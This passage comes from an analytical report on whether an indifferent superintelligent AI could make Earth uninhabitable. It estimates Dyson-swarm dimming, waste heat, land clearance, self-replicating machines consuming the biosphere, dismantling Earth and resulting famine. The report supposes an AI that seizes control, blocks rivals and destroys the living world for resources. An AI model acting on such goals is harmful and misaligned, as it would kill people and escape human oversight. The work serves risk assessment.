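The delay equation used earlier for factories gives a similar answer. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,100 W per square metre, so a square metre of collector supplies 3,000 W, of which 300 W lifts material. That lifts a little over a tonne a year, and the usable half makes 135 square metres of new collector. With a five-year delay and no wear, the growth rate satisfies

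g = 135·e^(−5g)

The solution is g = 0.98 per year, a doubling every eight and a half months. Growing from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes 55 doublings. Mercury lasts about 35 years by this method (own estimate), close enough to 31 years given the rough assumptions.

The five-year delay matters far more than any other assumption. If it fell to one year, the swarm would be complete after about 11 years instead of 40. Starting with a thousand times as many panels would save only seven years, and halving the collectors' efficiency would slow growth by about a tenth (own estimates).

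### Why the light would fade late

A swarm that doubles in area every eight and a half months is still at less than 1% of its final area five years before it is complete. People on Earth would notice no change in the sunlight for most of the project.

In *Welfare Biology and AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that covers what a superintelligence might do to wild animals, Drescher (2026) uses Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule to forecast how Earth's sunlight would dim. It would stay essentially unchanged through year 27 and drop by a few per cent in year 28, and most of the rest would be lost in the final two to three years.

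Those dates are probably about five years too early. They were calculated as if material blocked sunlight as soon as it left Mercury, but Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for it to become working collectors. When the last of Mercury was launched, the collectors in orbit would cover less than 1% of the sphere. Most of the dimming would come after that, between about years 32 and 36. Earth would have lost a tenth of its sunlight a little over two years before the swarm was complete, and half of it about eight and a half months before (own estimates).

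The swarm might also let more light through than its area suggests, because collectors would sometimes shade one another, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention as a minor drawback. If the collectors had the same total area as the sphere but were scattered at random, about 37% of the light would pass between them. Many plants can grow in a third of normal daylight if they stay warm. Cutting the light to 1% would require 4.6 times as much area, which would take another 19 months to build at the same growth rate (own estimates). There would be enough metal, because the mirror film needs to be only about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A sphere of film that thin would use a thousandth of Mercury's mass, not counting the struts that support it.

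### How large a gap would Earth need?

By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius *R*, catches as much of it as a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore

πR²/4πd² = (R/2d)² = (6.37×10^6 / 2.99×10^11)² ≈ 4.5×10^-10

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky treats this share as the sunlight an AI would give up by leaving a hole in the swarm for Earth, and he thinks an indifferent AI would refuse to do so. But a hole covering 4.5×10^-10 of a sphere at Mercury's distance would be about 2,500 km in radius and would let through almost none of Earth's normal sunlight, so it would not save anyone.

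The calculation would work if the Sun were a point. In fact it is a disc 109 times as wide as Earth, and every part of its face sends light to every place on Earth's sunlit side. Together these rays form a tapering beam, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At distance *r* from the Sun, the beam's radius is

b = R_S(1 − r/d) + R(r/d)

where R_S is the Sun's radius, 6.96×10^8 m. At Mercury's distance r/d is 0.39, so *b* is 4.3×10^8 m, or 67 times Earth's radius. A hole that wide takes up (b/2r)² = 1.4×10^-5 of the sphere, 30,000 times as much as Yudkowsky's figure. Through the smaller hole, someone on Earth would see only a thirty-thousandth of the Sun's face at any moment. That is about as bright as 13 full moons, enough to walk by but far too dim for crops (own estimates).

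The hole would also have to follow Earth around the Sun. Collectors at Mercury's distance orbit every 88 days, so they would repeatedly cross the sunlight headed for Earth. Drescher suggests fitting them with thrusters to avoid it. Flat collectors might only need to turn edge-on during each crossing, which takes six and a half hours (own estimate).

A simpler plan leaves a permanent gap all the way around the sphere, wide enough for the beam at every point in Earth's orbit. The gap takes up b/r of the sphere, or 0.7%. Drescher treats the Sun as a point and so gets much smaller figures for both plans.

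| Gap at Mercury's distance | Drescher's figure | With the Sun's real width (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Hole that follows Earth | 5×10^-10 | 1.4×10^-5 |
| Permanent band | 4×10^-5 | 7×10^-3 |

Drescher's figures would be right for collectors just inside Earth's orbit, where the beam has narrowed to the width of the planet. Most of the light that passes through a gap at Mercury's distance misses Earth, so an AI could recover most of the loss by placing more collectors further out, above and below the beam. Mirrors in the same places could send the light back to the inner swarm. With collectors out to nine-tenths of Earth's distance, the AI would lose only 0.06% of the Sun's output through the permanent gap (own estimate). These outer collectors would have to direct their heat away from Earth.

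An AI could also close the gap completely and light the Earth with lamps or lasers. If it converted captured sunlight into light for Earth at one-third efficiency, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take 1.4×10^-9 of the Sun's output (own estimate). In the forum thread *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, the questioner accepts a reader's point that an AI kind enough to leave Earth alone could probably redirect sunlight there using few resources.

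Yudkowsky's figure is therefore close to the least an AI would have to give up, but getting near it would require extra equipment that the AI would have to keep working. Drescher points out that even a swarm designed to spare Earth would gradually block Earth's sunlight if collectors failed, drifted and weren't replaced.

### What darkness would do

If all sunlight were blocked, photosynthesis would stop at once. Plants could live on stored sugar for days or weeks, but the tiny algae that feed most sea life store much less. People would run out of food long before they ran out of oxygen, because the air holds more oxygen than the decay of all living things could use up, by a wide margin.

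The Earth's temperature would depend on whether the swarm's heat still reached it. If none did, the Earth would go on radiating about 238 W per square metre. The air above each square metre loses about 10 million joules for each degree it cools, so with no other source of heat it would cool by about 2 °C a day at first. The middle of a continent could freeze within a week or two, while winds from the sea could keep some coasts above freezing for months (own estimates).

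Drescher expects the surface to freeze within months and the oceans to take centuries to follow, but gives no source for these times. Rough calculations support them. The top 50 metres of the sea would take about seven months to cool by 20 °C. Cold seawater sinks and warmer water rises, so much of the ocean would have to cool to its full depth before it froze, which would take about 12 years. Ice would then slow the loss of heat, growing to about 100 metres thick after a century and a kilometre after roughly 6,000 years, with liquid water still underneath (own estimates).

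A real swarm would probably keep the Earth warmer than this. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* explains a point from Dyson's original paper, that a swarm running steadily has to give off as much energy as it takes in. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, two-thirds of the energy becomes waste heat straight away. If the swarm radiated this heat equally in all directions as infrared, the Earth would absorb up to 227 W per square metre, almost as much as it now absorbs from sunlight. The two amounts are close because clouds and ice reflect sunlight well but absorb most infrared.

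The surface would still get colder, because much of the infrared would warm the upper air instead of the ground, and greenhouse gases would no longer keep the surface much warmer than the air above. A simple calculation gives an average of about −22 °C, or about 5 °C if the other third of the energy also turned to heat within the swarm (own estimates, assuming the Earth absorbs all the infrared and gets no greenhouse warming).

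A complete swarm of solar collectors inside Earth's orbit would make the planet dark, but not necessarily very cold. Surface temperatures would fall toward those of empty space, as Drescher expects, only if the swarm sent its heat away from Earth. At an average of 5 °C, many people could keep warm, but all their food would have to be stockpiled, grown under artificial light, or produced without light.

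### When a swarm heats the Earth

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but its infrared radiation could make the planet far too hot. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Ian Marius Peters (2025) looked for a place where a sphere of solar cells could work without killing life on Earth. Cells close to the Sun get too hot to be efficient, and cells anywhere inside Earth's orbit block the planet's light. He concluded that life could survive only if the sphere was larger than Earth's orbit. Even then, a complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

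The warming is so large because panels radiate from both faces. If a complete sphere of radius D catches the Sun's whole output L and turns it all into heat, its outer face must radiate L/4πD² watts per square metre into space. An inner face at the same temperature radiates the same amount into the sphere, where the Earth is.

A complete sphere of collectors at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would add 300 W per square metre to the 238 W the Earth already absorbs. Balbi and Lingam's formula for waste heat gives 65 °C of warming from this, before any feedbacks. In Leconte and colleagues' climate model, the Earth had no steady temperature once it absorbed about 24 W per square metre more than it does now. To add less than that, the sphere would have to be about 7.5 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn. It would need almost 380 times the area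 of a sphere at Mercury's distance (own estimates).

Peters suggests a partial swarm of solar collectors as a compromise. It would cover 22% of a sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun and use 1.3×10^23 kg of silicon, pv magazine reports. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into 1.56×10^25 W of electricity, nearly 800 billion times humanity's energy use today. Peters calculates that it would warm the Earth by less than 3 °C.

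That result probably depends on how the panels shed heat. If they radiated equally from both faces, the Earth would receive about 27 W of infrared per square metre, enough for about 8 °C of warming by the simple formula (own estimate). Panels that gave off less heat from the side facing the Sun would reduce this warming. A swarm owner who wanted to protect people would also have to stop adding panels, because two more doublings would cover 88% of the sphere.

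### Collectors close to Earth

A swarm around the Sun would have to catch about two billion times as much light as collectors between the Sun and Earth to dim Earth equally. Collectors that took 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth and turned a fifth of it into electricity would supply 3.5×10^14 W, only 17 times today's energy use. Given the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity, losing that 1% would eventually cool Earth by nearly 2 °C (own estimates). Widespread crop failures could begin well before the cold itself threatened everyone.

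In some climate models, losing between 6% and 9% of sunlight lets ice spread to the equator, the danger that worried Budyko. Collectors between the Sun and Earth would take that much light when supplying only 100 to 150 times today's energy use. Energy use on the middle path reaches that level in 2033, about two years before its waste heat on Earth would be enough to warm it by 12 °C (own estimates). The sea's stored heat would delay the ice, probably by decades.

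Few of today's plans would block much light. The orbits that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose follow the line between day and night, so satellites in them rarely pass between Earth and the sun. SpaceX's planned million satellites would block less than a hundred-thousandth of Earth's sunlight even if all of them were between Earth and the sun at once.

The dimming also depends heavily on how high the collectors orbit. A satellite at 650 km, on an orbit chosen at random, would be between the Sun and Earth more than a quarter of the time. At 36,000 km, the height of television satellites, it would be there only about 0.6% of the time (own estimates). An AI could avoid most of the dimming by building its collectors further out.

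There is one distant place where collectors would always block some of Earth's sunlight. It lies about 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun, where the gravity of the two bodies lets a spacecraft keep pace with Earth using little fuel. Collectors there would have constant sunlight and still be fairly close to Earth. About 1.5 million square kilometres of them, roughly the area of Mongolia, would dim the Earth by 1% (own estimate). But other places near Earth have almost as much sunlight, so an AI would gain little by concentrating its collectors there.

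### Which doubts about feasibility matter?

Nobody has mined another planet or built a machine that copies itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg ask what known physics allows and what engineers could plausibly achieve in future. They expect humans to have self-copying machines and advanced AI within the next few millennia, so their 31-year period begins only once the machines exist.

The paper raises some practical problems. Mercury's surface contains less iron than its core, for example, and the core would be hot when the machines reached it. These problems would probably delay the outcome rather than prevent it. If thin film worked, the machines could cover the sphere without digging near the core.

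Heat from the collectors falling back on the Sun would not be a serious obstacle either. Centauri Dreams' *Dyson sphere feedback* (2022) describes Huston and Wright's calculations of how surrounding collectors affect a star. Earlier work on heated stars found that a star with half the Sun's mass would last about half as long if bathed in radiation at 10,000 K. Collectors at Mercury's distance would be at only about 600 K. They would return roughly 1/7,000 of the energy that leaves the Sun's surface (own estimate).

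If collisions destroyed solar collectors as fast as the industry built new ones, the swarm would stop growing. A swarm that stopped at 1% coverage would leave Earth habitable, while one that stopped at 50% might not. Armstrong and Sandberg think published orbit designs and small course corrections would keep the collectors apart, but no one has tested this with even a tiny fraction of such a swarm.

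A better source of energy would also make a swarm less attractive. Drescher argues that fuel on Earth could not replace the Sun, since fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release only about half a day of the Sun's output. Jupiter contains enough to match the Sun's output for about 2,000 years. But if fusion plants near Jupiter gave off that much heat in all directions, about 13 W per square metre would reach the Earth, enough to warm it by about 10 °C at the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity (own estimates).

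The post *On Eating the Sun* argues that advanced AI will probably take apart the Sun itself within 10,000 years to use its mass for computers and fuel. Leaving a gap in the collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would then not help. This scenario is much more speculative than a swarm of solar collectors, and it would happen later.

The most important doubt is whether any superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument needs at least one that does, and that it fails if they would all stop at a few billion watts. He expects at least one to want it all because companies profit from AIs that work hard at difficult problems, so if one AI were content with very little, its makers would build another. This is a good reason to expect ambitious AIs while companies are still competing to build them, but a weaker one once an AI has taken control, because an AI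 that wanted little could then stop anyone from building a rival.

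## Could self-replicating machines consume the living world?

Machines that built copies of themselves from living matter could in theory consume the living world in months or even days, but nobody has built any. Ordinary machinery would be slower, but it could destroy most living things by covering the land they grow on.

### Land for panels, mines and factories

By 2000, people were already using 12% of the ice-free land for crops and another 22% for pasture, according to *The Human Impact on All Soil-Forming Factors during the Anthropocene*. An AI industry that ran on sunlight would need land mostly for solar panels.

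Binder estimated that panels covering all land would supply about 6×10^15 W, or 300 times today's energy use. Freitas got the same figure in 2000 from different assumptions, with collectors that turn 30% of the light into power for eight hours a day. The table gives this report's estimates of when each growth path, starting in October 2026, would need all land if all its energy came from panels on the ground.

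| Area covered by panels | Multiple of today's energy use | Slow path | Middle path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to all cropland | 30 | about 2200 | late 2031 | March 2027 |
| Half of all land | 150 | about 2280 | early 2034 | May 2027 |
| All land | 300 | about 2315 | early 2035 | June 2027 |

On the middle path, the panels would spread from an area the size of the world's cropland to all land in just over three years. If an AI left the farms until last, the panels would reach them about two months before covering everything (own estimate). It might build on farmland sooner, because farmland is flat and often close to roads and power lines.

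Hunger would probably threaten people before heat did. If the panels added as much heat as they supplied in electricity, covering all land with them would warm the Earth by roughly 3.5 to 9 °C (own estimate), which many people could survive if they had food. Nuclear plants need much less land, so an industry powered by them might leave most farmland usable until its heat ruined the harvests.

The objects people have made already weigh about as much as all living things, not counting water. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, added up the buildings, roads, machines and other objects in use. In 1900 these weighed 3% as much as living things. The two weights became equal in about 2020, give or take six years, at 1.1 trillion tonnes. People now add 30 billion tonnes a year, which averages more than one body weight per person every week.

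Nearly all of this mass came from rock and minerals, and the total mass of living things changed much less over the same 120 years. The larger loss happened over thousands of years. Elhacham and colleagues estimate that people have halved the mass of plants since farming began, by clearing and managing forests and farming the land. People did this mainly because they wanted the land the plants grew on, and an AI industry could displace living things in the same way without using any of their material.

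Human-made mass has doubled about every 20 years, almost exactly in line with economic output, according to *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*. If it also kept pace with energy use on the middle path, by late 2036 it would equal the mass of a three-metre layer of concrete over all land (own estimate). An AI would probably build fewer houses and roads per unit of energy, so the real amount could be much smaller.

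Scientists call this mass of buildings and machines the technosphere. Galbraith (2025) notes that it damages wildlife and the climate but also provides people with food, shelter and transport. If an indifferent AI built the next thousandfold expansion, people would suffer the damage and might get none of the benefits.

### Freitas's fastest case

Freitas studied a more direct danger, machines that would eat living things for carbon and fuel. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, compared with 0.03% for the Earth's crust. Ordinary rock also contains very little usable energy, so a machine that ate rock would need another power source.

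He began by ignoring every limit except the speed of copying. If a mass M₀ of machines grows exponentially, and τ is the time each machine takes to build its own mass, then after a time t the total mass is

M = M₀e^(t/τ)

which gives

t = τ ln(M/M₀)

Freitas's calculation starts with a single machine of 1.7×10^-18 kg and ends when the machines contain all the carbon in living things, which he estimated at about 1.2×10^15 kg. The ratio of these masses is 7×10^32, and its natural logarithm is about 76. With τ at 100 seconds, which he thought was near the minimum, the process would take 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

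This calculation is a poor guide to what could really happen. The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes, so by the same calculation they would consume the living world in about a day and a half (own estimate). They don't, because each kind can digest only certain foods, needs the right temperature and acidity, and soon exhausts the food within reach. A machine that ate everything would have to be far more versatile than any bacterium.

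Self-replicating machines might also run short of materials. In the designs that Freitas examined, sulphur was the scarcest element relative to what the machines needed, and waiting for enough of it could slow copying by up to 41 times. He thought better designs could avoid most shortages of other elements, such as nitrogen and phosphorus.

Slow machines would have to remove living matter faster than it regrows, which Freitas estimated would take between 20 billion and 500 billion tonnes a year. People already make 30 billion tonnes of objects a year, which would exceed his lower figure if the objects were made from living matter instead of rock.

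### The limit set by waste heat

Freitas found that heat would slow the machines long before they had consumed everything. In his main case, he assumes that building a kilogram of machine releases 100 million joules of heat. He then asked how fast the machines could complete their last doubling without raising the Earth's average temperature above a chosen level.

In his simplified energy balance, an Earth at temperature T radiates 2.8×10^7 × T⁴ watts and absorbs 1.75×10^17 W of sunlight. Without any machines, the two are equal at 281 K. At 285 K, which is 4 °C warmer, the Earth radiates 1.847×10^17 W, so the machines can release the difference:

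1.847×10^17 − 1.75×10^17 = 9.7×10^15 W

He put the mass of all living things at 5×10^15 kg, including water. At 100 million joules per kilogram, the heat comes to 5×10^23 J. The last doubling therefore takes

5×10^23 J / 9.7×10^15 W ≈ 5×10^7 seconds

or about 20 months. This is his best-known result. He chose 4 °C because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming at once.

The 20-month figure covers only the last doubling. Once the machines reach the heat limit, they can add only a fixed mass each second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before it. The earlier doublings take 10 months, 5 months and so on, which adds about 20 more months. By Freitas's method, the heat-limited phase would last more than three years.

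If the machines could tolerate more warming or released less heat, they could go much faster. The table converts some of his results into everyday units.

| Warming | Last doubling at 100 million J/kg | At 10 million J/kg | At 0.1 million J/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92 °C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

In the last row, the Earth reaches the boiling point of water. Freitas thought that machines that relied on chemistry in water would have trouble consuming material above that temperature. The last column uses a theoretical minimum from Drexler, and Freitas knew of no design that came close to it.

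### How much living matter is there?

Freitas probably overestimated the amount of living matter. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies and found that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half the 1,100 billion Freitas used. Halving the amount to convert shortens his 20 months to about 10. The newer total could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 either way, which gives a range of roughly 6 to 17 months (own estimates). The two-hour figure hardly changes, because halving the final mass saves only one doubling.

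His figure for heat also looks too high for machines that use living things as fuel. Dry wood releases about 19 million joules per kilogram when it burns, so the 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry living matter that Elhacham and colleagues estimate contain only about 2×10^22 J, one twenty-fifth of the heat in Freitas's calculation. At the rate he allowed for 4 °C of warming, the machines would use up this energy in about 25 days (own estimates). By then they would have built at most two-fifths of the carbon into copies of themselves, and they would need sunlight to convert the rest. Freitas recognised that chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert all living matter.

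Such a brief release of heat wouldn't warm the planet by 4 °C either. Freitas's energy balance applies to an Earth that has had time to settle at a new temperature, but 2×10^22 J would warm the top 50 metres of the sea by only about 0.3 °C (own estimate). He accepted that the sea and land could absorb the heat if it spread evenly, but argued that much of it would stay near the ground, trapped by a thin layer of still air among the plants.

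That local heating would be modest at first. In the 25-day case, the machines would release about 65 W per square metre averaged over all land, around a third of the average sunlight that reaches the ground. If they released as much heat as that sunlight, they could burn the average square metre of vegetation in about nine days (own estimates). Dense forest would take several times longer. Waste heat rules out the two-hour case, but it would slow the machines much less than the 20-month figure implies.

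### Would there be time to stop it?

Freitas concluded that people would have plenty of warning, because the heat from fast machines would be detectable and slow ones would leave time to respond. He recommended a ban on building machines that forage and copy themselves, constant infrared monitoring from satellites, and research into defences.

Within weeks, Finney (2000) objected in *Freitas on Gray Goo* that Freitas's 20-month case assumes the machines are trying to avoid detection. He thought this absurd because people would notice a missing city without measuring the Earth's temperature. He also pointed out that Freitas's estimate of 7 months for a hotter case would shrink to about three weeks if the machines released 10 million joules per kilogram instead of 100 million.

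Finney supported that lower figure by arguing that plants seem to need only 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon, a number from Freitas's paper. This comparison is mistaken because 38 million joules is about the energy released by burning plant tissue. It measures the energy the plant stores and leaves out the heat it loses while growing. But Finney is right that the result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency of machines that nobody has designed.

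McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, made the more damaging objection that machines don't have to convert a living thing to kill it. He estimated that if they turned a tenth of the living matter into copies of themselves and left the rest for later, they could spread about ten times faster than Freitas's heat limit allows. That would cut the 20 months to two, or to one with the newer estimate of the amount of living matter.

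Even tenfold may be too cautious. Ploughing up a hectare of grassland kills plants that contain several hundred times as much energy as the roughly 20 litres of diesel used (own estimate). Trees would also die long before a machine had consumed all their wood. Bar-On and colleagues find that stems and trunks make up about 70% of plant mass, and these are mostly wood that does little to keep the tree alive.

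The crops people depend on contain about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, or 2% of the carbon in plants. Machines limited to Freitas's 4 °C rate could consume that much in about five days (own estimate), so people could lose their food while most of the living world was still intact.

Detecting the machines might also be easier than stopping them. McCluskey compared them to AIDS, wildfires and invading armies, which people often detect early and still fail to contain. Freitas's most ambitious defence would use microscopic machines to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. He calculated that this would take 10 billion watts, less than a fifth of what data centres now use. But Finney noted that it would need some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable at a time when the machines it was meant to stop were still crude and wasteful. Those machines could be built years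 before the defence was ready.

If an AI already controlled the world, human defenders would matter very little. People might use satellites to detect the machines' heat, if they still had any satellites, but they could not respond. The AI would have reason to prevent an accident, since runaway machines might also consume its plastics and carbon fibre. But an AI indifferent to people would have no such reason to hold back machines it could control. The time people had left would then depend on the machines' speed and the AI's plans.

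### Could anyone build such machines?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made the best-known criticism of Drexler's idea of building things atom by atom. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction depends on many nearby atoms at once, so a machine would need a separate "finger" to control each of them, and the fingers would not all fit. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers instead of moving into place.

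Drexler answered in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes bring molecules together in the right position to react, and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, follow coded instructions. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and cannot make many of the materials that technology relies on, such as steel or silicon crystals.

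Smalley's objection counts against a machine that could place any atom anywhere. It is weaker against a machine that uses a limited set of reactions, which is all that self-copying requires, as every living cell shows. But cells also support Smalley somewhat, because in more than three billion years evolution has not produced an organism that eats everything.

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that people had paid too much attention to the danger of an accident. A factory that built products from molecules could stay in one place and run on purified chemicals, and it wouldn't need parts that could survive outdoors. A machine that fed on the living world would exist only if someone set out to make it. Freitas had also thought such a machine was very unlikely to arise by accident. These arguments are reassuring about the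 risk from careless engineers, but much less so about the risk from an AI that wanted the material in living things and didn't care what happened to them.

As of October 2026, there is no public record of anyone building a machine that copies itself from raw natural material. Physicists have been able to move single atoms since 1989, but only slowly and under controlled conditions. In 2023, researchers at New York University reported tiny DNA devices that assembled copies of themselves, but only from DNA parts the researchers had prepared. Neither result is close to a machine that could gather its own materials and energy outdoors.

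Opinions differ about whether greater intelligence could close that gap. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* put efficient "dry" nanotechnology, which, unlike cells, works without water, in the same class as faster-than-light travel, but called this a completely uneducated guess. The commenter thought artificial organisms were more feasible, but expected a plant-like one to take decades or centuries to do irreparable harm, because rivers, mountains, bad weather and people with chainsaws and herbicides would slow it.

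Known physics does not clearly rule out self-replicating machines, so an AI far more capable than people might eventually build them. Their speed is not established, because all the figures for it come from designs on paper. Extinction could also happen without them, since conventional robots and factories could clear the same land within a decade on the middle path.

### Is the living world worth burning?

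Soares argues that an AI would burn the living world because the energy would help it do everything else sooner. He recalled from an old calculation that living things contain about ten times as much energy per square metre as a day's sunlight delivers. This is about right for land, where living things contain an average of about 1.4×10^8 J per square metre and an average day's sunlight delivers 1.6×10^7 J, a ratio of about nine (own estimate).

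The living world contains about as much energy as humanity uses in 33 years. That is a large supply for an industry of today's size, but one 300 times larger would use it up in 40 days. If energy were the only limit on growth, burning everything at that point would advance industry's growth by at most 39 days on the middle path and 29 on the fast path. At 3,000 times today's energy use, the gain falls to about four days on either path (own estimates).

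Coal would be a better fuel than wood at the start, because the world's coal contains at least 15 times as much energy (own estimate) and the mines and railways to supply it already exist. But an indifferent AI could burn both, since dry wood yields far more energy than collecting it uses.

Christiano is right that the gain would be negligible for a mature industry, though a few weeks could matter to an AI racing against rivals. Burning human bodies would add almost nothing in either case, at most about six minutes of the 39 days (own estimate), because they contain about one ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things.

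An AI that wanted the land would clear the vegetation whether or not it was worth burning. One commenter objected that burning vegetation gives only a short-term boost in energy, and another replied that the AI could burn it and then install solar panels on the cleared land. Most of the damage would come from clearing the land, whatever happened to the wood.

### Taking the Earth apart

An AI could also want the planet itself for its rock and metal. To take the Earth apart, it would have to lift every piece against the gravity of all the rest. For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R, the energy needed is

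U = 3GM²/5R

where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67×10^-11 in standard units. With M = 5.97×10^24 kg and R = 6.37×10^6 m, this comes to 2.2×10^32 J, about a week of the Sun's output. The real figure is slightly higher, because the Earth is denser towards its centre.

Material from other sources takes less energy to obtain. Removing a kilogram of the Earth takes about seven times as much energy as removing a kilogram of Mercury. On the middle path, even if industry had devoted all its energy from the start to taking the Earth apart, it would not have produced enough until 2064 (own estimates). Heat from industry would have killed everyone decades earlier, unless industry had deliberately kept the Earth habitable.

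People could not live on the surface while machines took the planet apart. Even if only 1% of the energy used turned to heat on Earth, the machines would have to spread the work over about six million years (own estimate) to keep that heat below 24 W per square metre. Above that level, the Earth in Leconte and colleagues' model had no steady temperature.

An AI that wanted as much rock and metal as possible would give up far more by sparing the Earth than by letting sunlight reach it, because the Earth makes up half the combined mass of the four inner planets and the Moon. The giant planets probably contain dozens of Earths' worth of heavier elements, though most of that lies deep beneath hydrogen and helium.

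## How little disruption would kill most people, and what would kill the rest?

Most people would die long before machines covered the land or boiled the sea, because they depend on each year's harvest. The world stores roughly 800 million tonnes of grain, which would feed eight billion people for about five months if none of it went to animals (own estimate).

### Harvests under a dimmer Sun

The most detailed evidence on a sudden worldwide loss of food comes from research on nuclear war. In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues modelled how food supplies would change if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. Scientists dispute how much soot a war would produce, but the results show how dimmer light and colder weather affect crops, whatever the cause.

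Xia's team simulated six cases, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot. They used a climate model to find the changes in light, temperature and rain, then fed these into models of sea fisheries and of maize, rice, wheat and soybean crops. In the smallest case, sunlight over farmland fell by 10 W per square metre and the air there cooled by up to 1.5 °C. In the largest case, sunlight fell by 130 W per square metre, or about three-quarters, and the cooling reached almost 15 °C.

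The calories in the world's crops fell by 7% in the smallest case, by up to 50% with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% in the largest case. The team then worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year, once stored food had run out. They assumed that countries stopped trading food and that people ate half the grain now fed to livestock. Of the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, 255 million would have no food in the smallest case, 2.5 billion with 47 million tonnes of soot, and 5.3 billion in the largest.

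Without trade, losing about 60% of the harvest would starve half of humanity. But Xia's team found that a world with 47 million tonnes of soot could still feed everyone if it shared food equally, wasted none at home and gave no crops to animals. Under those conditions, half of humanity would starve only if the harvest fell by about 75% (own estimates).

These death tolls could be too high or too low. The team did not model the hardier crops that farmers might switch to, or the shortages of fuel and fertiliser that would make harvests worse. Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University found a similar pattern in 2025 with a different crop model, in which world maize production fell by 7% with about 5 million tonnes of soot and by 80% with about 165 million.

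Soot clears within about a decade, but an AI could keep its solar collectors in place. A much smaller loss of light can do as much damage if it lasts, because the Earth has time to cool fully. Permanently losing 5% of sunlight would eventually cool the Earth by about 9 °C, nearly twice the difference between today and the last ice age. Losing 8% would cool it by about 15 °C, as much as farmland cooled in the largest soot case (own estimates, using the IPCC's climate sensitivity).

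### Hotter farms, and farms without industry

Warming cuts harvests too. In 2017 Chuang Zhao and colleagues estimated from field experiments, crop models and harvest records that each degree of global warming would reduce yields of maize by about 7%, wheat by 6%, and rice and soybeans by 3% each, if farmers did not adapt. The average loss, weighted by calories, is 5–6% per degree. If every degree caused the same loss, the total would reach 60% at about 11 °C of warming (own estimate).

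That is far beyond the range of the evidence. Losses would probably speed up once summers became too hot for maize and wheat to set seed. But crops could start to grow in parts of Canada and Siberia that are now too cold for them.

Farms also depend on factories. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers et al., 2023) estimates how much yields of the same four crops would fall if power grids failed worldwide. It fits a statistical model to maps of yields, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate, then reduces or removes the industrial inputs. In the first year, farmers would still have enough diesel for their machines and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser, and yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. From the second year, with stocks gone and cattle pulling the ploughs, yields would fall by 35% to 48%.

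The damage would be greatest where farming is most industrial. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their yields, while Africa would lose about a quarter. These estimates are probably too low, because the model could not include the effect of modern crop varieties. The model also predicts, strangely, that rice would yield more without pesticides.

A loss of 35% to 48% is less than the 60% that would starve half of humanity, so losing these inputs would probably not kill most people by itself. But Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport keeps running, and many cities would starve if it stopped. Warming would add to the loss. If the two effects multiply, the world would lose 60% of its harvest at about 5 °C of warming without industrial inputs, compared with 11 °C with them (own estimate).

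An AI-run industry could deprive farms of these inputs without damaging the grid, by using the gas, electricity and shipping itself. Rising prices could make food more expensive than people can afford, even while there is still enough to feed everyone.

### How much heat can a person survive?

A resting person produces about 100 W of heat and has to lose it through the skin. In hot weather, this depends on sweat evaporating, which works better in dry air. Scientists therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. Air at 46 °C with 10% humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 22 °C. In completely humid air, the wet-bulb temperature equals the ordinary temperature.

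*An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) proposed that people cannot survive long at wet-bulb temperatures above 35 °C. The body's core is at about 37 °C, and the skin has to stay at 35 °C or below to draw heat out of it. At higher wet-bulb temperatures, sweating cannot keep the skin cool enough, so the body heats up until the person dies, however fit they are and however much water they drink.

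In the weather records they studied, for 1999 to 2008, the wet-bulb temperature never passed 31 °C, and its most common yearly peak was 26 to 27 °C. In their climate model, this peak rose by 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming. A typical place would therefore reach a wet-bulb limit *L* after warming of about

ΔT = (L − 26.5)/0.75

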